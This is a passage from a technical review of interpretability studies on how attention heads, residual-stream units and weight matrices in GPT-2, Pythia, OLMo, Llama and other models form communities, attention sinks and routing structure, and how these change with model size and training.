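Nearly half of GPT-2 small's channels are super-coupled, which is too many for a useful graph. Wang chooses edges with a different null model, which compares each channel with others of the same type that cross the same number of layers. In GPT-2 small, 1,051 of 28,512 channels (3.7 per cent) stand out from their comparison group and become edges. By the same standard, the share is 7.6 per cent in both Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B, which differ in size but have the same number of heads.

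In GPT-2 small, 133 of the 144 heads form one connected graph. Wang divides this graph into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads. Wang ran the algorithm from ten random starting points and found five communities in nine runs and six in the other. The modularity is 0.28. If heads in different communities have similar numbers of links, this implies that roughly half the connection weight runs between communities.

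Each community spans at least eight of GPT-2 small's twelve layers. The median distance between connected heads is five layers, compared with four for all eligible pairs. About 6 per cent of pairs one layer apart are connected, and 14 per cent of pairs ten layers apart. The method compares distant pairs only with other distant pairs, so this does not mean that distant heads overlap more strongly. Against a baseline of random directions, the notable connections are instead short-range, with super-coupling concentrated where heads in layers 2 to 6 write to heads one to three layers later.

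One community of 30 heads contains all five of the model's main induction heads. To test whether this community matters for copying, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat, and measured how much better it predicted the repeat than the original. Ablating the community, by fixing each head's output at its average, removed 94.7 per cent of this advantage. Ablating random sets of heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9 per cent. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8 per cent, so the other members also contribute. This is good evidence that a community identified from weights can contain a working mechanism, though Wang tested only this community on one task.

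The share of heads in the induction community also shows no clear trend with model size. It is 21, 12 and 26 per cent in GPT-2 small, medium and large, and 17 and 43 per cent in Pythia-160m and Pythia-2.8B. Wang describes the full division into communities only for GPT-2 small, so the published results do not show whether larger models have more communities.

### Routing and filtering inside a head

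Weights can also show how many different patterns a single head is able to produce. Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, start from a head's scores before softmax, where A(i, j) is the score that token i gives to token j. They split each score into two parts:

filtering: F(i, j) = (A(i, j) + A(j, i)) / 2

routing: R(i, j) = (A(i, j) − A(j, i)) / 2

Suppose the score from "cat" to "sat" is 5 and the score from "sat" to "cat" is 1. The filtering part, which captures how relevant the two tokens are to each other, is 3 in both directions. The routing part, which captures the imbalance between them, is +2 from "cat" to "sat" and −2 from "sat" to "cat". "Routing" here has a narrower meaning than attention routing in general, which depends on both parts.

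Jamil and Kapadia call a head routing-dominated if ‖R‖ is larger than ‖F‖. They examined 1,776 heads in the three smallest GPT-2 models, Pythia-410M and BERT-base, an older model that reads text in both directions. Few heads were routing-dominated. GPT-2 large had 48 out of 720 (7 per cent), and Pythia-410M had 17 out of 384 (4 per cent).

These counts come from scores on six short passages, but the weights alone suggest the same pattern. O'Desky (2026) isolated the symmetric part of the combined query-key matrix for each of 9,512 heads in fourteen models in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*. This part, which corresponds to filtering, was larger than in random matrices for 76 to 99 per cent of heads, depending on the model.

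The ratio is a flawed measure of what a head does. Adding the same number to every score does not change attention, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, but it enlarges the filtering part and makes the head look less routing-dominated. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the split also compares each score with one that the model never uses, because a word such as "cat" cannot attend to a later word such as "sat". Still, filtering seems to matter more in practice. Removing it from GPT-2 large raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 14 to 12,034, while removing routing raised it to 985.

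The balance also depends on what a model learns to predict. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (Saponati, Sager et al., 2025) found that, across many model families, query-key weights were more symmetric in models trained to fill in missing tokens than in models trained to predict the next one. Comparing a small BERT with a large GPT would therefore mix the effect of the training task with the effect of size.

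O'Desky's results show that a trend in one model family may not hold in others. He sorts heads by whether their symmetric part mainly raises the scores of tokens with similar vectors, mainly lowers them or does both about equally. The share that mainly raises them is 37 per cent in GPT-2 small, 54 per cent in medium and 64 per cent in large, which might suggest that heads become more alike as models grow. But across six sizes of Meta's OPT models, from 125M to 13B, the share stays between 71 and 79 per cent with no consistent trend. In the BLOOM family, it falls from 30 per cent at 3B to 23 per cent at 7.1B.

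### Six sizes with modified attention

Jamil and Kapadia also trained their own series of models, with 7M, 18M, 34M, 58M, 125M and 355M parameters. These models replace ordinary attention with scores computed from S − D, where S contains only routing and D subtracts a learned positive amount from each token's score for itself. They also lack layer normalisation, which ordinarily rescales the residual stream before it enters each layer.

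The measure is the effective rank of the routing part of the weights, but with a different formula from the entropy-based one: the sum of the singular values divided by the largest. Singular values of 6, 2 and 2 give 1.67 here, compared with 2.59 under the other definition. The minimum for a routing matrix is 2, because its singular values come in equal pairs. Jamil and Kapadia report three regularities across the six sizes:

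- The first layer approaches the minimum, from 2.84 at 7M to 2.06 at 58M and 2.00 at 355M.
- The last layer reaches 19 to 21 if heads have 64 dimensions and about 8 if they have 32, whatever the number of layers.
- The share of layers with an effective rank of 5 or less grows, from 33 per cent at 18M to 58 per cent at 125M and 92 per cent at 355M.

The layers at rank 5 or below number 2 of 6 in the smallest model, 7 of 12 in the middle one and 22 of 24 in the largest. The largest model therefore has only two layers above rank 5, fewer than either of the smaller ones. If diversity means the number of independent routing patterns available to a head, it falls in most of the network as these models grow.

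Ordinary transformers may not behave this way. In a 125M-parameter model with standard attention, the effective rank peaks at about 18 in the tenth of twelve layers and falls to 12 in the last. Restoring layer normalisation to the modified model also moves the peak to the middle. Jamil and Kapadia argue that standard attention and normalisation obstruct a structure that training would otherwise produce. The modifications may instead create the structure. The modified model also predicts text worse, with a perplexity of 37.4 against 27.9.

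To test whether the pattern is relevant to standard attention, researchers trained an ordinary 12-layer model with heads of only 8 dimensions in the early layers and 64 in the last two. It used 65 per cent fewer attention parameters, and its perplexity was 8.4 per cent higher. This suggests that early layers can work with much narrower heads. But the researchers did not train a model with the narrow heads in the late layers instead, so the experiment does not show that the early layers are the better place to cut parameters.

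Training time and depth also confound the trend with size. After 10,000 training steps, 58 per cent of the 355M model's layers had an effective rank of 5 or less, the same share as in the finished 125M model. The 355M model's share did not reach 92 per cent until step 23,000. The larger models also have more layers, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of depth from that of parameter count.

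### Possible and used connections

Weights show which channels exist but not how much information passes through them, so Wang describes the map as one of potential connectivity rather than traffic.

Jamil and Kapadia provide a rough estimate of the gap. In the five pretrained models, the effective rank of routing was two to seven times higher in the weights than on the passages they tested. For GPT-2 and Pythia, the values on text were between 2.0 and 5.2. But the passages were only 10 to 49 tokens long, and a score matrix for ten tokens cannot have a rank above ten. Longer and more varied texts might use more of the rank available in the weights.

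Models clearly use some of the connections that their weights make possible. Wang found that pairs of feed-forward neurons with closely aligned weights had a median correlation of 0.31 in their activity on ordinary text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. For attention heads, *Talking Heads* (2024) compares a weight-based score with a data-based measure in GPT-2 small and concludes that the weight-based score is usable when researchers first break the heads' matrices into components. A score for the whole head may miss a narrow channel that carries important information.

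Neither Wang nor Jamil and Kapadia calculate a participation coefficient. Doing so with Wang's method would take little compute, since mapping even Pythia-6.9B takes eleven minutes on one consumer graphics card. If the coefficient rose with model size, it would still describe only possible connections.

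## Evidence from attention patterns

Recording a model's attention on real text shows which tokens its heads attend to in practice. Balasubramanian (2026), in *All Routes Lead to Collapse*, did this for nine GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124M to 2.8B parameters, using 150 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each.

### Concentration and depth

For each head, Balasubramanian adds up the attention each token receives from all 128 positions. The maximum attention share is the largest of these sums divided by their total. If half the attention from every position goes to the first token, the share is 0.5.

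A head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would give the first token an average share of about 0.04. The first token would receive all of the first position's attention, half of the second's, a third of the third's and so on, for a total of 5.43 out of 128. Balasubramanian defines the onset of concentration as the first layer where the average share exceeds 0.20, and its completion as the first layer where it exceeds 0.50. The last column of the table gives a correlation explained below.

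| Model | Layers | Onset (0.20) | Completion (0.50) | Correlation with key-length variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | layer 2 (17%) | layer 4 (33%) | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | layer 4 (17%) | layer 5 (21%) | 0.45 |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | layer 8 (22%) | layer 11 (31%) | 0.59 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | layer 8 (17%) | layer 29 (60%) | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | layer 2 (17%) | layer 4 (33%) | 0.28 |
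| Pythia-410M | 24 | layer 6 (25%) | layer 6 (25%) | 0.05 |
| Pythia-1.0B | 16 | layer 4 (25%) | layer 4 (25%) | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | layer 3 (12%) | layer 4 (17%) | 0.19 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | layer 3 (9%) | layer 6 (19%) | 0.07 |

Concentration begins between 9 and 25 per cent of the way through all nine models. Balasubramanian concludes that larger Pythia models concentrate earlier, while the larger GPT-2 models take longer to finish concentrating.

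The Pythia trend is uneven, and much of it comes from dividing by the number of layers. Every Pythia model passes 0.50 at layer 4 or layer 6, so the larger models mostly add layers after that point. In GPT-2, completion occurs at a later layer with each increase in size (4, 5, 11, 29), but as a percentage of depth it first falls and then rises. The two families behave differently whether we measure in layers or percentages.

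Balasubramanian's explanation starts from the squared distance between a query q and a key k:

‖q − k‖² = ‖q‖² − 2 q·k + ‖k‖²

To attend to the nearest keys, a head would need all three terms of the squared distance between query and key, which are the query's squared length, a multiple of their dot product, and the key's squared length. The query's squared length is the same for every key, so it doesn't affect the softmax. The key's squared length is the same only if all keys have equal length, but ordinary attention leaves it out regardless. In the nine models, the standard deviation of key lengths averages 15 to 31 per cent of their mean. Balasubramanian argues that attention is therefore a poor measure of similarity, and that models compensate by concentrating it on a few tokens.

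In GPT-2, heads whose keys vary more in length also concentrate their attention more, and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.70 with model size. In Pythia, the correlation is weak, falls towards zero in the largest model, and is not statistically significant at 410M. An earlier draft of the paper claimed that the correlation changed sign as models grew and called this its sharpest finding. The sign change did not replicate, and all nine correlations are positive.

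Attention can also concentrate without variation in key length. Balasubramanian tested a 0.6B model that uses attention to choose among the outputs of earlier layers, with keys scaled to equal length. The model still gave its top source 64 per cent of the weight, where an even split would give 25 per cent. Gu and colleagues found that the first token attracts attention even though its key is unusually short, because the key points in nearly the same direction as the queries.

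In the same nine models, subtracting a baseline can reverse a trend. Eight directions capture 77 per cent of the variation in distances between keys in GPT-2 small and 74 per cent in GPT-2 XL, so the keys seem slightly more spread out in the larger model. With the token order shuffled, the figures are 51 and 42 per cent, so the excess over this baseline grows from 26 to 32 percentage points. In Pythia, the excess grows from 7 to 21 points, although the raw figure falls there too.

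### Attention sinks in larger models

The first token usually receives the largest share of attention. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports the proportion of heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that give it more than 80 per cent of their attention on average: 46 per cent at 8B, 73 per cent at 70B and 78 per cent at 405B. This change is larger and more regular than any in the GPT-2 and Pythia results.

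They had predicted it from the risk of over-mixing: each layer blends information from different positions, so after enough layers the tokens' vectors may become too similar to be useful. A change to one token can reach a later one by many paths, each passing through one position per layer. The product of the attention weights along a path limits how much of the change gets through. More layers, more heads or longer texts create more paths, but a head that attends to the first token, which carries little information, blocks many of them.

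To test whether attention sinks limit mixing, Barbero and colleagues made small changes to a text, such as replacing "greatest" with "best", and followed the effects through Google's Gemma 7B. The effects spread much further when the researchers removed the special token that marks the start of the text. This supports the idea, although removing a token that the model normally sees may disrupt it in other ways. The experiment covers only one model size.

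### How sinks hide differences between heads

Suppose two heads each give a share s of their attention to the first token and spend the rest on entirely different tokens. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between them is

(1 − s) · 0.69

If both heads give 80 per cent of their attention to the first token, the divergence drops from its maximum of 0.69 to 0.14, even though the heads still share no other token. *Deconstructing Attention* (2025) defines head diversity as the standard deviation of attention across heads, averaged over positions, which would also drop by 80 per cent. Each head's participation ratio would be at most 1.56 tokens.

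Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that usually attends to the start token, as an induction head does when it has no match. It becomes active only when the previous token is an apostrophe, and then attends to that apostrophe. Suppose this happens at two positions in a 100-token text, and another head responds to something else at two different positions. The heads would have identical patterns at the other 96 positions, so their average divergence would be only 0.03, even though they have different functions.

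The fall in diversity is partly real, because heads that attend mostly to a sink move little information. But a model can move less information at most positions and still be capable of just as many kinds of routing. Comparing average attention across models with different numbers of sinks cannot show whether some models have fewer kinds of routing or only use them less often.

### Separating sink heads from task heads

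Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked both kinds of head through the training of Pythia-1.0B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1B of its 7B parameters for each token.

The test texts consisted of random tokens, with a pair A B somewhere in the middle and another A at the end. An induction head should attend from the last A to B. Xu measured each head's attention to B, to the first token, to the previous token and to several other targets. A head's selectivity for a target is its attention to that target divided by a baseline for other positions. Xu classed each head by the target for which it had the highest selectivity, if that selectivity was at least 30.

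| Model | First-token heads at the end of training | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.0B | 57.8% | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | 80.9% | 3,048 billion |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 75.8% | 5,117 billion |

Xu treats a model as sink-dominated when at least 70 per cent of its heads are first-token heads, a level Pythia never reaches. In such models, classifying heads by their strongest target can miss those that perform a task. A head that gives 60 per cent of its attention to the first token and 30 per cent to B would count as a first-token head, even if the model relied on it for induction. Xu therefore uses a second screen, which accepts every head with an induction selectivity of at least 50, whatever its class. With this screen, Xu finds three induction heads in Pythia, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE.

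Induction heads and first-token heads also form at different times. OLMo had three induction heads and no first-token heads after training on 23 billion tokens. Between 117 and 264 billion tokens, the proportion of first-token heads jumped from 7 to 70 per cent. This would probably have sharply reduced the average difference between heads, even though the number of induction heads stayed roughly constant.

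Some individual heads changed function during training. Early in Pythia's training, ablating three heads that later lost the induction pattern reduced accuracy on the test by 10.2 percentage points. By the end of training, all three had become sink heads, and ablating them had no measurable effect. In OLMoE, one former induction head had started to attend to earlier copies of the current token, which is another step in induction. Ablating it still reduced accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with only 0.3 points for a head that had become a sink.

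For this task, the screen and the ablations together separate resting heads from working ones. But a head that rests when the input is random tokens might still act on apostrophes. The later ablation results are less certain because Xu had only one training run per model and the finished models answered only 4 to 5 per cent of the test items correctly.

The study also shows why sink counts are hard to compare across model sizes. The three models have similar active parameter counts, but their final proportions of first-token heads differ by up to 23 percentage points. Training time explains some of this difference. After 264 billion tokens, 70 per cent of OLMo's heads were first-token heads, compared with 58 per cent of Pythia's after 300 billion and 51 per cent of OLMoE's after 419 billion.

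Deeper models might have a larger share of sinks just because a larger share of their layers are middle layers. Xu found no first-token heads in the first two layers of any model at any point in training. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) similarly reports that attention to the first token is low in early layers, highest in the middle and lower again near the end. If only the first two layers lacked sinks, at most 83 per cent of heads could be sinks in a 12-layer model, compared with 96 per cent in a 48-layer model. Depth could explain only about three points of the increase in Llama 3.1 in this way, because its smallest model already has 32 layers.

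Xu calls the absence of attention sinks in the first two layers an architectural property. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is a counterexample, since it is in the first layer and attends to the start token by default.

### Attention without the sink

One way to correct for sinks is to remove the first token's attention and rescale the rest to sum to one. If two heads have equally strong sinks, this restores the divergence the heads would have without sinks. *ProxyAttn* (2025) applies the correction to long texts and finds that different heads still favour many of the same tokens. Sinks therefore explain only part of the similarity between heads. However, rescaling can also exaggerate noise, because if a head gives 98 per cent of its attention to the first token, the correction multiplies the rest by 50.

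In *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2023) also left out the start token when they compared Meta's original LLaMA models with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions trained further to follow instructions. They gave the models about 150 short sentences from science articles, averaged attention over heads, and measured how far the averages diverged between models. As a reference, they used the divergence between two releases of Vicuna 13B that differed only in small details of training.

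The 7B and 13B models diverged by more than the reference in all three families, while instruction training caused a divergence above the reference only in Vicuna 13B. Size therefore changed attention more than instruction training did, but the reference makes the size effect look more certain than it is. The reference compares two Vicuna releases that started from the same LLaMA weights, whereas Meta trained LLaMA 7B and 13B separately. Two separately trained 7B models might also diverge by more than the reference.

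Gao and colleagues tested how well three simple patterns predicted attention: attention to the first word, the previous word or the current word. In the deeper half of the network, these patterns predicted attention less well at 13B than at 7B, which suggests that the larger models' attention depended more on the particular sentence. They found a similar change between 13B and 30B.

This finding is compatible with the Llama 3.1 result, in which larger models had more heads fixed on the first token, although the two seem opposed. Gao and colleagues removed the start token before measuring, so a larger model could give more attention to that token and distribute the rest less predictably. The findings come from different generations of Llama, so they do not establish that both changes happen in the same model.

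The researchers also used attention to predict how people's eyes moved as they read the sentences. For native English speakers, predictions from the 7B model scored 53 per cent as high as predictions from other readers' eye movements, and those from the 65B model scored 64 per cent as high. The predictions combined all the heads in a layer, and the larger LLaMA models have more heads per layer, so some of the improvement could come from having more predictors.

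### Comparisons with brain networks

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Geometric Space for Topological Alignment*, compared 62,480 heads from 151 language, vision and multimodal models with seven human brain networks found in scans of people at rest. They turned each head into a graph whose nodes are token positions or image patches, then compared the graphs with the brain networks on five measures, including clustering and average path length.

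Chen and colleagues calculated the edges mainly from each head's weights and from position embeddings, the vectors that encode where a token is, rather than from recorded attention. Llama, Qwen and many other recent models have no separate position embeddings, so the researchers used another model's. In a check on two Qwen models, attention averaged over real inputs gave similar results.

They report effects of size only for vision models. In standard vision transformers, larger models resembled the brain networks more. In the DeiT family, which was partly distilled from an older type of image model, the proportion of heads that matched a brain network fell with size. The training method can thus reverse the effect of size, so trends in partly distilled families such as Qwen3 should be interpreted with caution.

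Even a clear trend in language models would be hard to interpret because, as Chen and colleagues point out, two networks can have identical values on these measures but perform completely different computations.

### Interpreting a change in attention

Besides model size, the length of training texts, the amount of training and the design of the attention mechanism can change how concentrated attention is. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) finds that models trained on longer texts have lower attention entropy at every test length. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that attention in Pythia sharpens as training continues, and that sharply focused heads exist at all three sizes it examines. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) raises entropy in most layers by relaxing the rule that attention weights must sum to one.

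Parameter count may have little effect on attention patterns if the number of layers and heads stays the same. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) finds very similar entropy patterns in two Qwen3 models that differ in width but not in layers or heads. The comparison relies on plots, without a statistical test, but it suggests that researchers should separate the effects of width from those of depth and head count.

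A model can have a weaker attention sink without using its whole input more evenly. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) compares two small models, one of which has an extra gate on its attention. The gated model gave less attention to the first token but relied more heavily on the end of the text.

Concentration also does not show whether routing is useful. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) cautions that low entropy neither identifies what a head attends to nor implies better performance. Recorded attention can show which tokens heads attend to in particular texts and how often their attention falls on a sink. Determining whether later parts of the model use the information that a head copies requires measuring the head's output or intervening on it.

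## Participation coefficients of residual-stream units and weight modules

Two studies have computed participation coefficients in language models for individual residual-stream units and whole weight matrices, besides the work on attention heads. Neither compares model sizes within one family, so neither can show a trend with size. Both are relevant to the earlier question of whether a node's coefficient predicts anything about what the node does.

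### Communities in the residual stream

Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 4 E4B, and OLMo 3 7B. For OLMo, they compared the randomly initialised model with checkpoints from step 471,000 of pretraining (about a third of the way through) and the final step (1.41 million).

Their nodes, which they call units, are the coordinates of the residual stream. Llama and OLMo have 4,096 of them, and Gemma has 2,560. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each model on 1,000 samples from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded every unit at the last token, once before each attention step and once before each feed-forward step. At each of these points they built a graph:

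1. They correlated every pair of units across the 1,000 samples.
2. They kept each unit's 20 strongest correlations, positive or negative, as edges.
3. They divided the graph into communities with a version of the Leiden algorithm that accepts negative edges.
4. They computed each unit's participation coefficient from the absolute edge weights.

These edges are functional, so they don't show that one unit affects another. The algorithm found between 6 and 87 communities per layer, so the coefficient's maximum varies from 0.83 to 0.99, but Fernando and Guitchounts compare units only within the same layer.

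### What the coefficient predicts

They used the Jacobian to test whether units that bridge communities have a larger effect on the stream. The Jacobian is a matrix that describes how a small change before a layer grows or shrinks after it. Suppose we raise one unit by 0.01 before a layer. After the layer, that unit is 0.012 higher than it would have been, and a second unit is 0.005 higher. The combined change is √(0.012² + 0.005²) = 0.013, so the layer has amplified the change 1.3 times. The amplification for each unit is the norm of that unit's column in the Jacobian.

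In each layer, Fernando and Guitchounts compared amplification in the tenth of units with the highest participation and the tenth with the lowest. Before training, the two groups did not differ significantly in any of OLMo's 32 layers. By step 471,000, the high-participation units had significantly larger amplification in 14 layers, and by the end of training in 24. Llama showed the same effect in 16 of its 32 layers. In Gemma, only 4 of 42 layers showed it, and 13 showed the reverse.

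High- and low-participation units differ only slightly in amplification. In the median layer of the finished OLMo, the two groups' averages are 0.25 standard deviations apart, compared with 0.12 at step 471,000 and 0.13 in Llama. If amplification followed a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, a random high-participation unit in OLMo would have higher amplification than a random low-participation one about 57 per cent of the time. The groups aren't matched for the number or strength of their connections, so some other property of well-connected units could explain the gap.

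The result also depends on the method used to find communities. The table shows, for each of four methods, in how many of the 32 layers high-participation units had significantly larger amplification. Infomap looks for groups in which a random walker on the graph would stay for a long time.

| Method | OLMo, untrained | OLMo, step 471,000 | OLMo, final | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden, main version | 0 | 14 | 24 | 16 |
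| Leiden, resolution 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Leiden, resolution 2 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Infomap | 0 | 3 | 4 | 15 |

Fernando and Guitchounts say they chose the main version because its communities were the most stable, and that the other methods give the same qualitative pattern. The second claim seems right for OLMo, since the count starts at zero and rises with training under every method. It is overstated for Llama, because one method finds the effect in only one layer and another in only three.

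The untrained OLMo is a valuable null model here. Communities of units explained more of the Jacobian's variation than random groups of the same sizes in all 32 of its layers, by a wider margin than in any trained model. One likely reason is that an untrained layer barely changes the stream, so the same units stay correlated from one layer to the next. Because communities also appear without training, finding them in a trained model isn't evidence that training produced them. Fernando and Guitchounts recommend that studies of activation graphs report an untrained baseline whenever they can.

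For attention routing, the main limitation is that each Jacobian comes from passing a single token through a layer on its own. A head with only one position to read from gives it an attention weight of 1, whatever the query and key. The amplification therefore reflects what the value and output matrices and the feed-forward network do to a vector, not how information moves between tokens.

### The reversal in Gemma

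Fernando and Guitchounts explain the reversal by the type of operation a layer performs. Each layer responds most strongly to changes in certain input directions, and the response appears in certain output directions. Their self-alignment measure is the overlap between a layer's 64 leading input directions and its 64 leading output directions. It equals 1 if the two sets coincide and, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, about 0.016 if they are unrelated. A layer with high self-alignment mostly stretches or shrinks a change within the same directions, while one with low self-alignment moves it into other directions.

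High-participation units tend to have larger amplification than low-participation units in layers with self-alignment above about 0.5, and smaller amplification in layers with self-alignment below about 0.1. Gemma fits this pattern well. Its self-alignment averages 0.005 in the early layers, 0.061 in the middle layers and 0.660 in the late layers, and only its last four layers show larger amplification for high-participation units.

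This explanation fits the other models less well. Llama's first five layers have an average self-alignment of 0.073, which should reverse the effect, but Fernando and Guitchounts describe Llama's effect as uniformly positive. The middle and late layers of the untrained OLMo average above 0.95 and show no effect, so high self-alignment is not enough to produce the effect without training.

The explanation is also a correlation between two measurements and leaves open why bridging units should behave differently. Part of the answer may lie in how amplification works. The Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a matrix R for the layer's own contribution to the stream, and the squared amplification of unit i is

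1 + 2 · R(i, i) + ‖R_i‖²

R(i, i) is the unit's effect on itself through the layer's computation, and ‖R_i‖ is the size of its effect on all units. The middle term matters more when the layer adds little, and the last term dominates when it adds a lot. Self-alignment is high in late layers largely because they add relatively little. With the identity removed, Llama's self-alignment stays below about 0.20 in every layer. So amplification may mainly measure how much a unit reinforces itself in some layers and how much it influences all units in others, and participation could be related to these two quantities in opposite ways.

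### Directions shared between layers

Fernando and Guitchounts measured how closely the directions in which one layer writes most strongly match those to which the next layer responds most strongly, using the same method as for self-alignment. If training made neighbouring layers cooperate closely, we might expect a high overlap. The average is 0.016 in Llama, which is the chance level, and 0.016 in Gemma, which is below chance for its narrower stream (0.025). The finished OLMo averages 0.032, twice the chance level. Removing the identity from the Jacobian leaves Llama close to chance but raises OLMo to 0.060, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 in layers 6 to 14. These are still low on a scale from 0 to 1. Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that the layers use the stream as a shared workspace, with at most weak coordination between neighbours.

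Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, seem to find the opposite. Across more than 30 models, the leading directions of different layers were strongly related, and this coupling accounted for about 80 per cent of the variance in the models' benchmark scores. It correlated more strongly with the scores than parameter count, depth or width did. In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, coupling developed during training.

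The two results are compatible because the measures compare different directions. Suppose two neighbouring layers both read from dimension 1 and write to dimension 2. They are perfectly coupled by Aubry and colleagues' main measure, because their inputs match and their outputs match. They have no alignment by Fernando and Guitchounts' measure, because the second layer doesn't read what the first one writes. Aubry and colleagues also left out the identity, and their Jacobians include the effect of context because they ran whole prompts through the models. Strong coupling in their sense means that layers act on the stream in similar ways, whether or not one layer reads what another writes.

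Chance-level alignment between whole layers is also compatible with specific connections between heads. Wang found many pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that overlap more than random pairs do. Most of a layer's 64 leading directions could belong to its feed-forward network. Two of Wang's three channels, those for keys and queries, do not contribute to a single-token Jacobian.

Fernando and Guitchounts also multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to measure how many independent directions remain after passing through the whole model. They used a third version of effective rank, which applies the entropy formula to squared singular values. It is about 436 for Llama's last layer alone, but 6.7 for all 32 layers together. The figure for Gemma is 5.9, and OLMo's falls from 326 before training to about 42 after. The input can change in thousands of directions, but a few of them account for nearly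 all of the effect on the output.

To find the cause of the bottleneck, Fernando and Guitchounts split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues, which describe how much it stretches certain directions, and a remainder that feeds some directions into others. Deleting the remainder raised the effective rank about sixfold in all three models. Replacing it with random numbers of the same total size raised Llama's effective rank to 216, so the bottleneck depends on the specific structure that training produced. The calculation leaves out everything that attention brings in from other tokens, so it doesn't support their inference of an upper limit on how many independent features a model can carry from input to output in one pass.

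### Whether coordinates are meaningful units

Unlike a head, which is a distinct component that a researcher can remove, a coordinate of the residual stream may be just an arbitrary axis. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) explains that rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights to compensate yields a model that computes exactly the same function. But the rotation would change the correlations between units, and therefore their communities and participation coefficients.

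In practice, some axes become special during training, which *Off-Axis, On Purpose* attributes partly to Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts each weight separately. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, also found that the values of individual units continue smoothly from layer to layer. We would expect some continuity anyway, because the stream is a running sum. Rotating the stream at random and repeating the participation analysis would directly test whether the effect depends on the particular coordinates.

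Individual residual-stream units are hard to compare between models because each model can use different coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) examined nine copies of Pythia-70M that differed only in their random starting point. The residual streams of any two copies differed by what looked like a random rotation, and undoing it recovered most of the match between them. Unit 500 in one copy therefore has no counterpart in another copy, let alone in a larger model. A study of model size could compare how participation is distributed across units, but it could not follow the same unit from one size to the next.

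### From skills to weight matrices

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, used much larger nodes. Each node is one of a layer's seven weight matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and three in the feed-forward network. They call these matrices modules, a word Guimerà and Amaral use for communities. They studied Llama 2, its chat version, and Vicuna, all with about 7 billion parameters.

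They linked these matrices through 53 cognitive skills, such as reasoning, working memory and empathy. The procedure has three stages.

First, they took up to 100 questions from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills each question required. Suppose that in one dataset 80 questions need reasoning and 40 need reading.

Next, they pruned the model separately for each dataset by deleting the weights whose removal should increase its errors least. A matrix's importance for a dataset is the share of its weights that survive, multiplied by one minus the change in accuracy. If accuracy changes by 0.10 and 75 per cent of matrix A survives, its importance is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675. If half of matrix B survives, its importance is 0.45.

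Finally, they multiplied the skill counts by the importance values and added up the results over all datasets. With our single dataset, A scores 54 for reasoning and 27 for reading, while B scores 36 and 18. The weight of the edge between A and B is the sum of the products, 54 × 36 + 27 × 18 = 2,430. The edge between two matrices is strong if they are important for the same skills, whether or not any information passes between them.

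Several choices make the graph hard to interpret. The skill labels come from another language model, and they include abilities such as echoic memory, the brief retention of sounds, which written questions hardly test. The accuracy term gives the least weight to the datasets on which pruning does the most damage. Because a query matrix contains the queries of every head in its layer, the graph cannot show whether those heads all do the same thing or all differ.

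### High participation without a baseline

Bhandari and colleagues ran the Louvain community algorithm 100 times, counted how often each pair of matrices ended up in the same community, and derived the final communities from those counts. They used two pruning strategies. Block pruning deletes weights within a component, such as a head, while channel pruning deletes them along paths that run through many layers.

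Under both block and channel pruning, most matrices had participation coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0. Within-community z-scores ranged from about −3 to +3 with block pruning and from −4 to +3 with channel pruning. Matrices had more distinct roles under block pruning, where some were central to their own community and others connected several, while participation was uniformly high under channel pruning. Bhandari and colleagues describe the pattern as consistent across Llama 2, its chat version and Vicuna, so further training for conversation seems to have changed it little.

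These values are high. On Guimerà and Amaral's scale, most of the matrices would be connectors or kinless nodes. *Preterm‐birth alters the development of nodal clustering and neural connection pattern* describes a lower threshold, 0.3, as widely used to identify connector hubs in adult brains, and nearly every matrix would exceed it.

But the method may produce high participation coefficients by itself. Skill counts and importance values are never negative, so almost any two matrices share some importance and the graph starts out very dense. Bhandari and colleagues thin the networks to address this, though they aim to preserve the overall structure. If a matrix has edges of similar weight to all the others and there are ten communities of equal size, its coefficient is 0.90 regardless of how the model works. They also choose the largest number of communities that their clustering suggests,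 which raises the maximum possible coefficient. Without a null model, we can't tell how much of the 0.6 to 1.0 range reflects the language models themselves.

### Fine-tuning selected communities

If each community supports particular skills, training only that community should improve those skills efficiently. Bhandari and colleagues matched datasets to communities with similar skill profiles and trained either the matching community, an equally large random set of matrices, or all the matrices.

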